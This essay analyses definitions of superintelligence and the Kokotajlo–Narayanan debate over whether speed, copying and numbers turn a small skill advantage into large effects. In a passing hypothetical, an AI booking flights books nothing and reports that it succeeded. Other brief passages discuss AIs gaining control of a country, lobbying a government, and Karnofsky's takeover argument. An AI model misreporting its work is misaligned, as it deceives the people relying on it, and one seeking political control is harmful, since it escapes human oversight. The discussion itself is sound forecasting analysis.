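The median score is zero, so the AI needs three times the best human's score. If the best researcher at a company is one in a thousand, that researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The AI has to be about 9.3 standard deviations above the median, a level that roughly one person in 10²⁰ would reach. For comparison, 10²⁰ is nearly a billion times the number of people who have ever lived.

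Percentiles have an advantage over doublings because, like dominance, they depend only on who does better than whom. Rescaling the scores, the problem that Chalmers raised, therefore doesn't affect them.

Using imaginary people also changes how the definition works near a ceiling. If almost none of them reach the highest possible quality of writing, an AI that does could be one in 10²⁰ at writing even though its novels are hardly better than those of the best living writers. This version is therefore easier to defend against Narayanan, but it allows an AI to be "vastly better" by a margin that no reader would notice. Nobody could check the percentile against real people either.

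| Term and date | Tasks | Standard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, April 2025 | AI research | Matches the best researcher, with 30 times the speed and numbers | Kokotajlo and Lifland |
| Artificial superintelligence, April 2025 | Every cognitive task | Twice the lead that the best professional has over the median | Kokotajlo and Lifland |
| Superintelligence, June 2025 | Every important or relevant cognitive task | Better than the best humans by any margin | Limitless Podcast |
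| Strong AGI, November 2025 | Virtually everything humans can do | At least as good as top humans, but faster and cheaper | Kapoor and colleagues |
| TED-AI, December 2025 | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as good as top experts | AI Futures Project |
| Artificial superintelligence, December 2025 | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice the lead, measured by percentiles | AI Futures Project |

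The stronger definitions are closer to the traditional ones. In 1965, I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the word, used it for any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper that criticises the usual framework, similarly describes superintelligence as exceeding human intelligence in practically all domains. Good's and Bostrom's definitions refer to many activities or domains rather than a single scale. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to a one-dimensional scale therefore applies to the familiar picture of intelligence as a ladder, but not to these definitions.

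Kokotajlo and Lifland also use the stronger sense in interviews. In October 2025, on the podcast of the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo spoke of "true superintelligence that's miles better than the best humans at everything", including being more charismatic than the most charismatic people and able to learn on the job with as little data as a person needs. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland described superintelligence as "much better than the best humans at every cognitive task". When the interviewer asked why the scenario had superhuman AI arriving in 2027, Lifland first asked which milestone the interviewer meant, because the answer depends on it. He recalled that when they began writing the scenario, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 for general human-level AI and perhaps 2030 for superintelligence.

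A critic could complain that the forecasters defend the weak definition and then forecast the strong one. The complaint is partly fair, because an argument that AI could slightly outdo the best people at everything doesn't show that it could vastly outdo them. The two levels may be far apart. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that human researchers with a fixed supply of hardware would need about 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, with an 80 per cent interval from 2.3 to 380 years. But the forecasters publish the two levels as separate milestones, and their latest scenario depends on the difference. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the group presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, has governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that they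 would pause in the mid-2030s at AI that dominates top experts, so he evidently treats the two levels as different.

### Who chooses the tasks

In the debate, Kokotajlo told Narayanan to list every domain he considered important and asked whether AI systems would ever be better than humans at all of them. This is a good way to answer a charge of incoherence. If Narayanan lists only tasks that an AI could someday win, he has described a possible superintelligence. If he includes a task that no AI could win, the two disagree about that task, but both understand the definition well enough to disagree.

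Defining superintelligence by "relevant" tasks without listing them works less well for forecasting. Two people could both expect superintelligence by 2035 but have different lists in mind, so one could turn out right and the other wrong. The tasks have to be relevant to some question. If the question is whether AI will speed up its own development, the relevant tasks are coding and research, and the first three milestones in *Takeoff Forecast* cover only those. If the question is whether people will keep their jobs, the list should contain paid work. If the question is whether AIs could gain control of a country, skills such as persuasion, hacking and planning matter more than most occupations do.

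In the December model, a TED-AI must be able to fully automate 95 per cent of remote-work jobs in the United States if it is dropped into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do them all at once, since there may not be enough computers, but it must be able to do any 10 per cent of them with half of the country's AI computing power. A superintelligence must do 95 per cent of the jobs at the higher standard. To compare large and small professions fairly, the group imagines that everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance test, had trained for the job, and takes the median of those people.

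This list is much easier to apply than "every relevant task", but it brings back the weights that dominance was supposed to make unnecessary. A job that a million Americans do counts a thousand times as much as a job that a thousand do. These weights suit a question about employment, and they are at least public, and no forecaster chose them to favour an AI.

Economic definitions don't support every conclusion that Kokotajlo draws. He argued in the debate that superintelligent AIs would be better at lobbying than the best lobbyists, and so could help their companies win over the government. That follows if superintelligence is defined as covering every relevant task, but not if it is defined as the ability to do 95 per cent of remote jobs, because few people are professional lobbyists and lobbying could fall within the 5 per cent that the system can't do. Anyone who uses the economic definition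 and then predicts political influence needs to argue separately that the system could lobby well.

The choice also matters to lawmakers. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's terminology, warns that explicit definitions can affect policy agendas and how well laws can be enforced. Under an agreement to halt below superintelligence, like the one in *AI 2040*, inspectors would have to tell when a company had exceeded that limit. They could test systems on a fixed list of jobs, but they could hardly test whether a system was better at everything important when each government would decide for itself what was important.

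### A list that changes

A fixed list of tasks can go out of date. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it often move to another, and the economy comes to depend more on the work that machines still do badly. In the article the two camps wrote together, Kapoor and colleagues agree that this will probably continue until AI is much stronger. For example, automating one part of AI research would make another part the bottleneck, so progress would speed up, but not dramatically.

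Suppose AI can do 95 of the 100 tasks in an economy, and people move to the remaining 5 and to 20 new ones, such as checking the machines' output. AI now wins at nearly every task on the old list, but at none of the tasks people do for a living. If we keep updating the list to match people's work, people will always be ahead on it, because we remove each task once a machine wins it. With a fixed list, a system might pass by doing jobs that no longer exist. The December model has this second problem, since it tests every future AI on today's jobs.

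The joint article suggests a better solution, which is to add learning itself to the list. If an AI can learn unfamiliar work at least as well as the best people can, new tasks give people only a temporary advantage, or none, so nobody has to predict what those tasks will be. The three months of preparation in the December model partly test this ability, though only on jobs that already exist.

In the joint article, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to still have plenty of work, such as controlling AI systems and deciding how people should use them, even in a distant future where AI could automate most cognitive tasks. This work belongs on the list of tasks when it depends on ability, as when someone has to spot a mistake in a machine's work. But it can also involve roles that we reserve for people. No AI can give a patient's consent to an operation, for example, because only the patient's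 own decision counts as consent. Leaving such roles off the list is reasonable, since no increase in ability would let a machine fill them.

### One stubborn failure

If a definition requires an AI to win every task, a single loss disqualifies it. An AI with a 99 per cent chance of winning each of two hundred independent tasks will usually lose at least one, but its chance of winning at least 190 is above 99.99 per cent. This is a strong reason to prefer "virtually all" to "every", as Bostrom did and the AI Futures Project now does.

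Real failures aren't independent, however. A system that sometimes misreads the screen could fail at part of nearly every remote job, and the December model requires it to automate each job fully. So one widespread weakness could still keep it far below 95 per cent.

People also have to decide whether being better at a task means doing better on average or never failing badly. Kapoor and colleagues agreed in November 2025 that none of them would be much surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may pick an inconvenient departure time, but won't send the customer to London by accident. An AI might find better flights than any agent on 99 bookings, then book nothing on the hundredth and report that it had succeeded. Whether it is better than the agent depends on how bad that failure is. Kapoor and colleagues'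 definition of strong AGI addresses this by requiring the AI to match top humans in reliability too.

A system that couldn't write a good sonnet but did everything else better than the best humans would fail Kokotajlo's definition, but its effects on the world would be almost the same as if it had passed. In a note to the joint article, the forecasters acknowledge that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if AI spends a long time at top-human level in most jobs before reaching it in nearly all. In the *AI 2040* plan, as 80,000 Hours describes it, AI stays paused below superintelligence, yet only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs in 2036–37 and countries cap their economic growth at one doubling a year.

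Meeting the definition may be enough to make an AI extremely important, but an AI can be important without meeting it. A critic who shows that superintelligence is far off hasn't shown that less capable systems are safe or ordinary. Forecasters shouldn't treat superintelligence as the point at which everything changes, and they mostly don't. Kokotajlo, for example, told Narayanan that he expects continuous progress with no sharp lines, and that the milestones only summarise it.

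### The definition that both camps accepted

In the joint article, Kapoor and colleagues define strong AGI as AI systems that do at least as well as top humans at learning, adapting, generalising to unfamiliar situations, acting autonomously and coordinating with one another. They describe such systems as "humans in the cloud" that could, in general, do virtually everything humans can do just as well, but faster and more cheaply. They note that superintelligence is one of the other names for such AI. Their definition doesn't require the systems to surpass top humans in quality, so it is closest to Kokotajlo's weak definition, with "at least as well" in place of "better".

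The two camps agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all. Today, a person whose task AI takes over can usually move to another one. But a strong AGI would by definition be at least as reliable as top humans and at least as good at learning and adapting, so they conclude that it would also be better at moving to new tasks. The definition allows a tie, but matching a faster and cheaper competitor wouldn't help human workers much. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in such a world their view would have failed or would no longer be useful.

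They add that AGI, however it is defined, is a joint property of a system and its environment, so nobody can tell whether a system is an AGI by examining the system alone. The same model might do a hospital doctor's job well with access to patients' records and feedback on earlier decisions, and badly without them. They therefore think that no company will build strong AGI purely in a laboratory, for example by making language models larger. Development would require a long period of interaction with the real world, which would limit its speed.

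Many clear properties depend on surroundings in this way. Sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, so we have to name the liquid when we ask whether it dissolves. The AI Futures Project's December definition similarly specifies the present day, a large company's resources, three months of preparation and a share of the country's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor might want a fuller description, perhaps with the laws and working practices of each industry, but they would then be asking for the definition to be completed. Whether developers can get the necessary experience quickly or must wait years for it is an empirical question.

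The agreement largely answers the charge that this kind of definition is incoherent. Narayanan and Kapoor use strong AGI to draw a conclusion, and they say its early arrival would count against their thesis. They also predict that people will outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next fifty years. That prediction could be true or false only if it makes sense to compare people and AIs job by job. They do not call strong AGI impossible, and they allow that it might come gradually, in which case their framework could remain helpful during the transition.

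Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they accepted the definition only for the purposes of one article, and that matching top humans differs from vastly surpassing them. The second point has some force, because "vastly" needs a measure, and both of the forecasters' measures have problems. But if it makes sense to say that an AI does a job as well as the best person, it also makes sense to say that another AI does it slightly better, and Kokotajlo's weak definition requires only that. Narayanan and Kapoor also have an objection that doesn't depend on incoherence. They think no one can reasonably foresee and plan for the end of a gradual route to strong AGI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it more likely than not that AI will reach strong AGI within a decade.

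## Speed, copying and numbers: how a small advantage could have large effects

In their Limitless Podcast debate, Narayanan asked Kokotajlo why a superintelligence only slightly better than the best humans at everything would have a very large economic effect. If people got a little better at something, he said, nobody would expect GDP to grow tenfold. Kokotajlo answered that the small advantage in quality would come with much larger advantages of other kinds. An AI could work many times faster than a person, its owners could copy it, and there could eventually be more AIs than people.

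### A million aliens

Kokotajlo asked Narayanan to imagine that a million aliens land on Earth. They have tentacles and are slightly better than the best humans at everything, but are otherwise much like us. They would found a colony, which would be very productive and probably strong militarily. Then we would learn that their population doubles every six months. Kokotajlo said on the Limitless Podcast that they would outnumber us in "a few years" and be a competitor species in "a couple of years".

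His arithmetic overstates the aliens' growth a little. Growing from one million to eight billion takes about 13 doublings, since 2¹³ is 8,192, and at six months each that is 6.5 years. After two years there would be 16 million aliens, slightly fewer than the population of the Netherlands. The slip doesn't damage the argument much, because a country of 16 million in which everyone could do the work of the best surgeon, the best chip designer and the best general would already be a serious competitor.

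The aliens are barely better than us at each task, so what makes them alarming must be the breadth of their skills, their numbers and their growth. The thought experiment also assumes that they act together and for their own ends. Narayanan replied that people could choose not to let an AI population grow, whereas they have no such choice about the aliens.

The number of AIs depends on how many chips there are and how efficiently the chips run them. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the amount of agent work all the AI chips sold so far could do grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. That means it doubled about every 5.5 months, slightly faster than the aliens. Computing capacity in general grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Newer chips, which are better at running agents, explain much of the difference,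 and Epoch expects the growth in agent capacity to slow. If it fell to 2.6-fold a year, 13 doublings would take more than nine years.

The starting number may be much higher than a million. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, based their estimates on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production. They estimate that the computing power produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. If the aliens started at 100 million, they would pass eight billion in just over three years. However, these are estimates of what the hardware could support, and delays in building data centres could hold back its use. Today's agents also aren't better than the best humans at everything, so the estimates are evidence about how many aliens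 there would be, not about whether they will arrive.

### Speed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The ladder of species, which Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, shows only differences in quality. Kokotajlo's aliens are mostly a collective superintelligence.

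None of these requires a single scale of intelligence. We can compare two translators' speed by timing them on the same document and checking that the translations are equally good, and we can compare the size of two workforces by counting the workers. We can even compare quality task by task, as the task-based definition does. Speed has no single number either, since an AI might write code a hundred times as fast as a person but fill in an online form more slowly. But an AI that was faster than people at every task on a list would dominate them in speed too.

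Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), an appendix to *AI 2027*, supplies most of that scenario's figures for speed and number of copies. Dean expects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6 per cent of its computing power, each at fifty times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. At that speed, an AI gets through a year of thinking in about a week. His detailed table gives lower figures of 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is perhaps thirty times human speed, since a token is a word or part of one.

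A worker who thinks fast may still finish slowly, because they also have to wait for programs to run and for other people to answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore define the thirtyfold speed in their milestones by how long the tasks take.

A company can run more copies of a model by running each one more slowly, and Dean works through an example with a thousand specialised chips. To produce one token for each copy it is serving, a chip has to read the whole model from memory, along with the working notes of every copy. The model takes up 5 terabytes, and the notes of 440 copies take up another 11. The chip can read 720 terabytes a second, so it reads all 16 terabytes about 45 times a second, and each copy produces about 45 tokens a second. Together, the thousand chips run 440,000 copies. If groups of ten chips instead share the reading and each group serves only ten copies, each copy produces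 1,350 tokens a second, but the thousand chips run only 1,000 copies.

The second arrangement is thirty times as fast but produces only about a fifteenth as many tokens in total. Speed is therefore expensive, and a company would pay for it mainly when each step of the work depends on the one before. The number of AIs isn't fixed either, since the same chips could run a smaller number of fast AIs or a larger number of slow ones. Estimates of an AI population therefore make most sense as estimates of how much work it could do. Li and Bye, for example, write that agents could easily log more hours than all American knowledge workers do today.

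### Copying

Training a surgeon takes more than a decade and produces one surgeon. A company that has trained an AI can copy it with everything it has learned, so a rare skill can become common once one system has it.

When *AI 2027* came out, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. Alexander gave the example of Elon Musk, who is known for going from worker to worker at his rocket company, SpaceX, asking whether they can make their part faster. Alexander thought this method is limited by the number of hours in Musk's day. If a rocket has 10,000 parts, Musk can only follow up on a few of them, but a company could assign a separate copy of an AI to each part full-time, even if the AI were no better at this than Musk.

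Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were as good as its median researcher. The median answer was 6.25 times. A real company already has some top researchers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the gain over a real company would be about 2.5 times.

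Copies of an AI also share its weaknesses. If an AI gets one question in ten wrong, and every copy makes the same mistakes, a vote among a million copies will still be wrong one time in ten. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this by multiplying their estimate by a factor between 0.28 and 0.95, which they admit is a wild guess.

Narayanan made another objection to copying in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in the magazine Asterisk. Running a successful company means having an edge over other companies, and he asked how an AI could have an edge if everyone else could use a copy of it. Both recognised that some abilities are relative to the competition. But this limits what copying can do only where success means beating a rival. A thousand laboratories that all use the same excellent chemist can all discover drugs. Even in business,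 if every other company has the same excellent manager, a company without it will do badly. Cotra suggested that human chief executives might then have to let AI make all their decisions. Narayanan agreed that companies were heading for a world where they couldn't compete without AI, but compared going without it to running a company today without the internet.

### Numbers

Patel doubted that large numbers of AI researchers would help much. He pointed out that people used to say Napoleon was worth 40,000 soldiers, but ten Napoleons aren't worth 400,000. He had also heard that only 20 or 30 people at a leading AI company make most of the discoveries about how to train its main models. If more researchers were so valuable, he would expect the companies to hire every mathematics PhD from Harvard to do this research.

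Kokotajlo replied that he and his colleagues assume "massive diminishing returns" to more minds working in parallel. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, having thirty times as many researchers makes AI research only about three times as fast. If the same rule held for smaller and larger increases, each doubling of the workforce would make research about 25 per cent faster. After 13 doublings, the aliens' population would be about 8,000 times as large and their research about 18 times as fast.

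Other kinds of work divide more easily. Twice as many farmers with twice the land and tractors can grow roughly twice as much wheat, and the same is true of factories and, to some extent, armies. So the growth of the alien population matters more for production than for scientific discovery, but only if land, machines and materials grow with it.

Large numbers of AIs would also have to be organised. Patel thought that a new society of AIs would need a long period of trial and error, as humans did before they developed governments and joint-stock companies. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the AIs have six to eight months for this. When Patel suggested five years instead, Kokotajlo answered that at fifty times human speed this would be 250 years for the AIs, enough for empires to rise and fall. At that speed, his own six to eight months would be about 25 to 33 years. Alexander added that the AIs would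 start with everything humans have written about management, and that their developers could train them to cooperate.

Kokotajlo's calculation works for lessons that the AIs can learn among themselves, such as how large a team should be or who should check whose code, but not for lessons that depend on slower events outside. If a company wants to know whether its customers will renew an annual contract, AIs running at fifty times human speed still have to wait a year to find out.

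### No better than the brightest humans

These arguments hold even if AI never surpasses the best humans. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander writes that even if superintelligence is impossible, we would still face AIs that match our greatest geniuses, "Einstein, Mozart, and Machiavelli all rolled into one", but work many times faster than we do and can be copied in any quantity.

This is a good fallback against the claim that human performance is near its limit, because it works even if the claim is true. If no possible symphony is better than Mozart's, an AI could still write thousands that are just as good. But Alexander is still assuming extraordinary breadth, since no human has ever combined the abilities of Einstein, Mozart and Machiavelli. Someone who thinks that AI's uneven abilities will keep it far below humans at some important tasks has no reason to accept the fallback.

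Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had made an argument based on the number of AI systems three years earlier, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumed systems of roughly human ability because he thought that people who rejected talk of superintelligence were dismissing the danger too quickly. Because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, he argued, whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

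Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to work at human speed. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a year of work takes about 3 × 10²¹ operations. The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, there would be three million copies, which is still more than the number of people any AI company employs. The conclusion therefore holds even with large errors in the inputs, but it assumes AI that can really stand in for a person.

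Karnofsky's argument and Alexander's fallback position are better answers to Narayanan's question than a tiny advantage in quality. If AIs that only equal the best humans would have large effects because they are fast and numerous, the tiny advantage explains little of those effects.

### The surgeon in the hospital

Narayanan's main reply on the Limitless Podcast was that speeding up one step often does little for the whole process. One surgeon may be much faster than another, he said, but surgery is only a small part of what happens in a hospital. The internet let people look up a fact at once instead of going to the library, but it didn't bring the tenfold improvement in knowledge work that people expected, because the other steps became the bottleneck. He expects the slowest task to limit each job and the least productive sector to limit the whole economy.

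A simple formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a project takes one year, and AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast. That share now takes *p*/*s* of a year, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The whole project therefore goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the reasoning in 1967 to argue that adding processors to a computer has limited benefits.

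| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Gain if AI is 50 times as fast | Gain if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |
| 100% | 50 | No limit |

If AI speeds up 80 per cent of the work, making that part infinitely fast instead of fifty times as fast hardly shortens the whole job. If the speed-up stays at fifty times but covers 99 per cent of the work instead of 80, the whole job gets done about seven times as fast. In Narayanan's hospital example, a patient might have a two-hour operation and stay for five days. A surgeon who worked fifty times as fast would send the patient home less than two hours earlier.

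However, the surgeon is faster at only one task, while Kokotajlo's superintelligence could also read the scans, plan the beds, order the supplies and write the discharge letter. It couldn't speed up anything that isn't cognitive work, such as the healing of the wound, or any decision that people insisted on making themselves. The amount it couldn't speed up would differ a lot between, say, writing software and testing a vaccine. So the example is a better argument against expecting much from AI that is superhuman at a few things than against expecting much from a superintelligence.

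The formula also describes only how long one project takes, so it doesn't tell us how many projects can run at once. Copies of the surgeon wouldn't shorten anyone's stay, but a hospital with more surgeons and more beds could treat more patients. Similarly, AI scientists couldn't shorten a trial that follows patients for five years, but a company with many of them could prepare a hundred trials at once if it could find enough patients. Because speed and numbers run into different bottlenecks, an argument about one may not apply to the other.

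### How thirty times the speed becomes 25 times the progress

When Narayanan asked what would cause the acceleration, Kokotajlo gave AI research as his first example. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that AIs that are only as good at AI research as the best humans, but thirty times as fast and thirty times as numerous, would speed up progress in AI software 25-fold. The estimate rests on small informal polls and much guessing, so it is mainly useful for showing how a forecaster can allow for bottlenecks.

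Kokotajlo and Lifland begin by imagining that every researcher at a company works thirty times as fast. The company's chips are no faster than before, so each hour of a researcher's work has only a thirtieth as much computing power for experiments. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that with a tenth of their computing power they would work at about 60 per cent of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that researchers at the leading companies depended more on computing power, so they lowered this to 40 per cent, then extrapolated to 22 per cent for a thirtieth of the computing power. At 22 per cent of thirty times their usual speed, the researchers would work about 7 times as fast as usual. Extrapolating from the poll's own answer in the same way would have given about 14 times.

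They multiply the 7 by 3 for the larger number of researchers and by 2.5 because all of them are as good as the best. Then they roughly halve the result because copies lack diversity, which leaves 26. Another method, based on a survey of five people who had worked at leading AI companies, gave 24. They also tried listing every way the AIs might help and multiplying the gains, which gave 417. That felt too high to them, so they relied on the other two methods.

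By Amdahl's law, a thirtyfold increase in speed produces a sevenfold gain if about 11 per cent of the work can't go any faster. The forecasters don't use the formula, but they clearly don't assume that output rises in proportion to speed. In AI 2027 itself, the company has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at thirty times human speed, but its software progress is only four times as fast as before. Narayanan had taken the forecasters to believe that a million fast copies would make things go a million times faster, and he apologised when Kokotajlo told him that their estimates never come close to that.

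The 25-fold estimate is a reasonable answer to Narayanan's question, at least in outline, because it doesn't require the AIs to surpass the best human researcher in quality. But it applies only to AI software, and Kokotajlo said in the debate that his group hadn't done the same analysis for other fields, such as rocketry or plumbing.

The most dramatic figures in *AI 2027* depend on more than speed and numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a 250-fold acceleration from superintelligent AI researchers and a 2,000-fold one from full superintelligence. By definition, the superintelligent AI researchers are no faster or more numerous than the ones behind the 25-fold estimate. The extra gains come from quality, mainly from better judgement about which experiments to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this judgement alone could become at least a thousand times as valuable as that of the best humans,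 because they see no sign of sharply diminishing returns near the top of the human range. Someone could accept the 25-fold estimate but reject this much bolder claim.

### Heavy tails

For fields outside AI research, Kokotajlo relied on the heavy-tail argument, which holds that where the best people are far ahead of ordinary professionals, the limit of performance is unlikely to lie just above them. This argument has some good statistical support. Suppose the share of people who are at least *x* times as productive as a typical professional is 1/*x*². The best of 10,000 people will then be about 100 times as productive as a typical one, and the best of a million about 1,000 times. By contrast, the tallest of a million men is less than 5 per cent taller than the tallest of 10,000. When a tail is heavy, larger samples keep including people who are far better than the previous record, so the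 record is a poor guide to what is possible.

But the tail of any real distribution has a limit, and we can't tell where it is from a sample of humans, particularly if physics or the task, rather than human brains, sets the limit. The argument gives a reason to expect some room above the best human, but it doesn't establish how much.

It also doesn't answer the point about the hospital. Heavy tails are evidence about *s* in the formula, how fast a worker can become, while Narayanan's surgeon example concerns *p*, the share of the work that goes faster. If AI speeds up 80 per cent of a project, increasing its speed on that part from fifty to five hundred times human speed raises the overall speedup only from 4.6 times to just under 5 times.

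### Going around a bottleneck

Kokotajlo told Narayanan that sometimes "you can sort of route around that bottleneck". Alexander told Patel something similar about medicine. If the only way to cure cancer involved a very slow step, that step would determine how long the cure took. But he expects several ways to exist, and he thinks superintelligent AIs would look for the one with the fewest delays.

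The formula assumes that the AI does the work in the same way as people did, which is a real weakness in applying it to AI. Suppose a team can solve a problem in 100 days, of which 20 go on physical tests that nobody can speed up. An AI that thinks fifty times as fast would need 21.6 days with the same method, making it 4.6 times as fast as the team. Suppose a second method replaces most of the tests with laborious calculation, leaving only 3 days of testing but taking people 300 days in total. People would never choose it, but the AI could finish it in about 9 days, making it 11 times as fast as the team using the first method.

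Kokotajlo and Lifland expect something like this in AI research. When labour is cheap and computing power is scarce, a company can run smaller experiments, check each one for mistakes beforehand, and have an AI monitor it and stop it once the result is clear. People could do this now, but it would take too much of their time.

Whether another route exists depends on the problem, though. Patel asked what a million superintelligences could have done if someone had told them to cure cancer in the 1960s. If the cure requires simulating a cell in detail, they would first have had to develop modern computer chips, which took decades of work in physics, chemistry and manufacturing. Every fast route to a cure might depend on that same slow work. Cotra and Narayanan discuss a similar worry about AI itself. Narayanan expects the need to learn on the job to slow AI down, and he doubts that there is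 a good enough way around it. But he said that if AI could apply what it learns from games and simulations to messier work, this would count heavily against his view.

### SpaceX and Boeing

In his last reply, Kokotajlo measured the whole process instead of its steps. To build rockets, SpaceX and Boeing both have to deal with design, testing, suppliers, regulators and assembly lines that don't work the first time. Kokotajlo estimated on the Limitless Podcast that SpaceX still makes progress about five times as fast as Boeing. He expects a company run by superintelligences, with the money and legal authority to take charge of factories, to be faster than SpaceX by a similar margin.

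This is the right kind of evidence to answer the surgeon example, because a comparison of whole companies already includes their bottlenecks. It shows that a process full of delays can go much faster under different management. But the factor of five is a rough impression of two companies, and Kokotajlo picked one of them because it was unusually successful. SpaceX is also more willing than Boeing to let rockets explode, is owned differently, and is free of old products and contracts, and none of these is a difference in intelligence. Patel objected that even SpaceX needed two decades of experiments, after others had been building rockets for half a century. And a gap between an average company and an excellent one doesn't show that an equal gap exists above the excellent one.

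The forecasters' estimates for industry, however, are fairly modest. Alexander told Patel that the fastest conversion of factories they could find was in the Second World War, when American car makers needed about three years to reach a rate of one bomber an hour. He and Kokotajlo guessed that superintelligences could convert car factories to make robots three times as fast, in about a year. Kokotajlo gave Narayanan a range of three to five times as fast. By Amdahl's law, an AI that works fifty times as fast as people would produce an overall speedup in that range if between a fifth and a third of the work didn't speed up at all. The forecasters therefore allow for quite large bottlenecks, though perhaps not for all those Narayanan has in mind.

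Kokotajlo also asked Patel how long an army of superintelligences, with the American president's full support, would need to build a robot economy that could keep going without humans. Kokotajlo guessed about a year. Patel said he would have to think about the numbers, but suggested 2040 or so, roughly ten years longer. Kokotajlo replied that in that case they agreed on the core model.

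## Whether AI should be compared with people who use AI

The arguments about surgeons, rocket companies and a million aliens all compare AI with people. Narayanan told Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast that an unaided biological human against an AI is "the wrong comparison in the first place". If people stay in control and use AI as a tool, he said, improvements in AI are in effect improvements in human intelligence, as he and Kapoor understand it.

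### Ability that depends on tools

Narayanan and Kapoor's best conceptual argument is probably that human ability consists largely in mastery of tools, so the brain alone doesn't set the limits of what people can do. This argument doesn't depend on whether intelligence has a scale. Astronomers today can detect planets around other stars. An astronomer in 1600 had the same kind of brain but couldn't do this, because the telescopes, cameras and mathematics didn't exist yet. We credit the discovery to the astronomers and don't say that the telescope is better at astronomy than they are. On this view, a graph that shows AI rising past a flat line labelled "human" is wrong, because better AI should raise the human line too.

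In their guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Alexander ignored this premise when he appealed to evolution on the savannah in his reply for the AI Futures Project. They ask whether he thinks they would expect a savannah-dweller who time-travelled to the present to predict elections. They also object that he presents the continuing change in human performance as a refutation of their view, when it is central to that view.

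The complaint is fair about Alexander's savannah comparison but less fair about the rest of his argument. He also says that the baseball player Mark McGwire with steroids certainly outperformed Ty Cobb without them. He lists recent improvements in forecasting, including the methods the forecasting site Metaculus uses to weight many people's predictions and Squiggle, a tool for building probabilistic models. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the current state of the art is teams of people with simple automated tools. But he argues that somebody writing in 1980 would have put the limit at professional pundits, so today's best performance is a poor guide to the limit.

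Both sides therefore agree that tools raise human performance, but they disagree about whether a machine working alone could beat the team. The savannah example is irrelevant to that question, and Alexander's history of forecasting doesn't settle it. His history shows that forecasting had room to improve, but people with better methods and tools made all the improvements he lists, so Narayanan and Kapoor can claim them as examples of their view.

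Narayanan and Kapoor use two comparisons. Their prediction about forecasting compares AI with a human team that has "simple automated tools". Their general claim compares AI with people who have the help of AI, but they don't specify how good that AI is. An AI could beat a team that has only simple tools, so the prediction could turn out to be wrong. But if the general claim lets people copy the best AI forecaster in the world, no AI could do much better than they do.

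### A person on a train

Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project also borrows from the parody about supersized machines. He asks whether a person on the roof of a train is, in a sense, bigger than either the person or the train alone. The combination may be bigger, but the train is still larger than the person and still dangerous to anyone standing on the track.

The joke about a person on top of a train leaves out that the person may be driving it, which is the part that interests Narayanan and Kapoor. It also makes their case look stronger than it is in one respect. A person who climbs onto a train always adds their full height, but a person who joins an AI on a task may improve the result a lot, make no difference, or make it worse.

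We can therefore decide between the two comparisons by asking what the person adds. Let *H* be the score of the person alone, *A* the score of the AI alone and *T* the score of the two together. Then

AI's contribution = *T* − *H*, and person's contribution = *T* − *A*.

Khosravi and Huo (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* that an organisation should keep a human–AI team only if both of these differences are positive when averaged over many tasks. Comparing AI with people who use it is informative only if the person's contribution is positive, because otherwise the pair can do nothing that the AI can't do alone.

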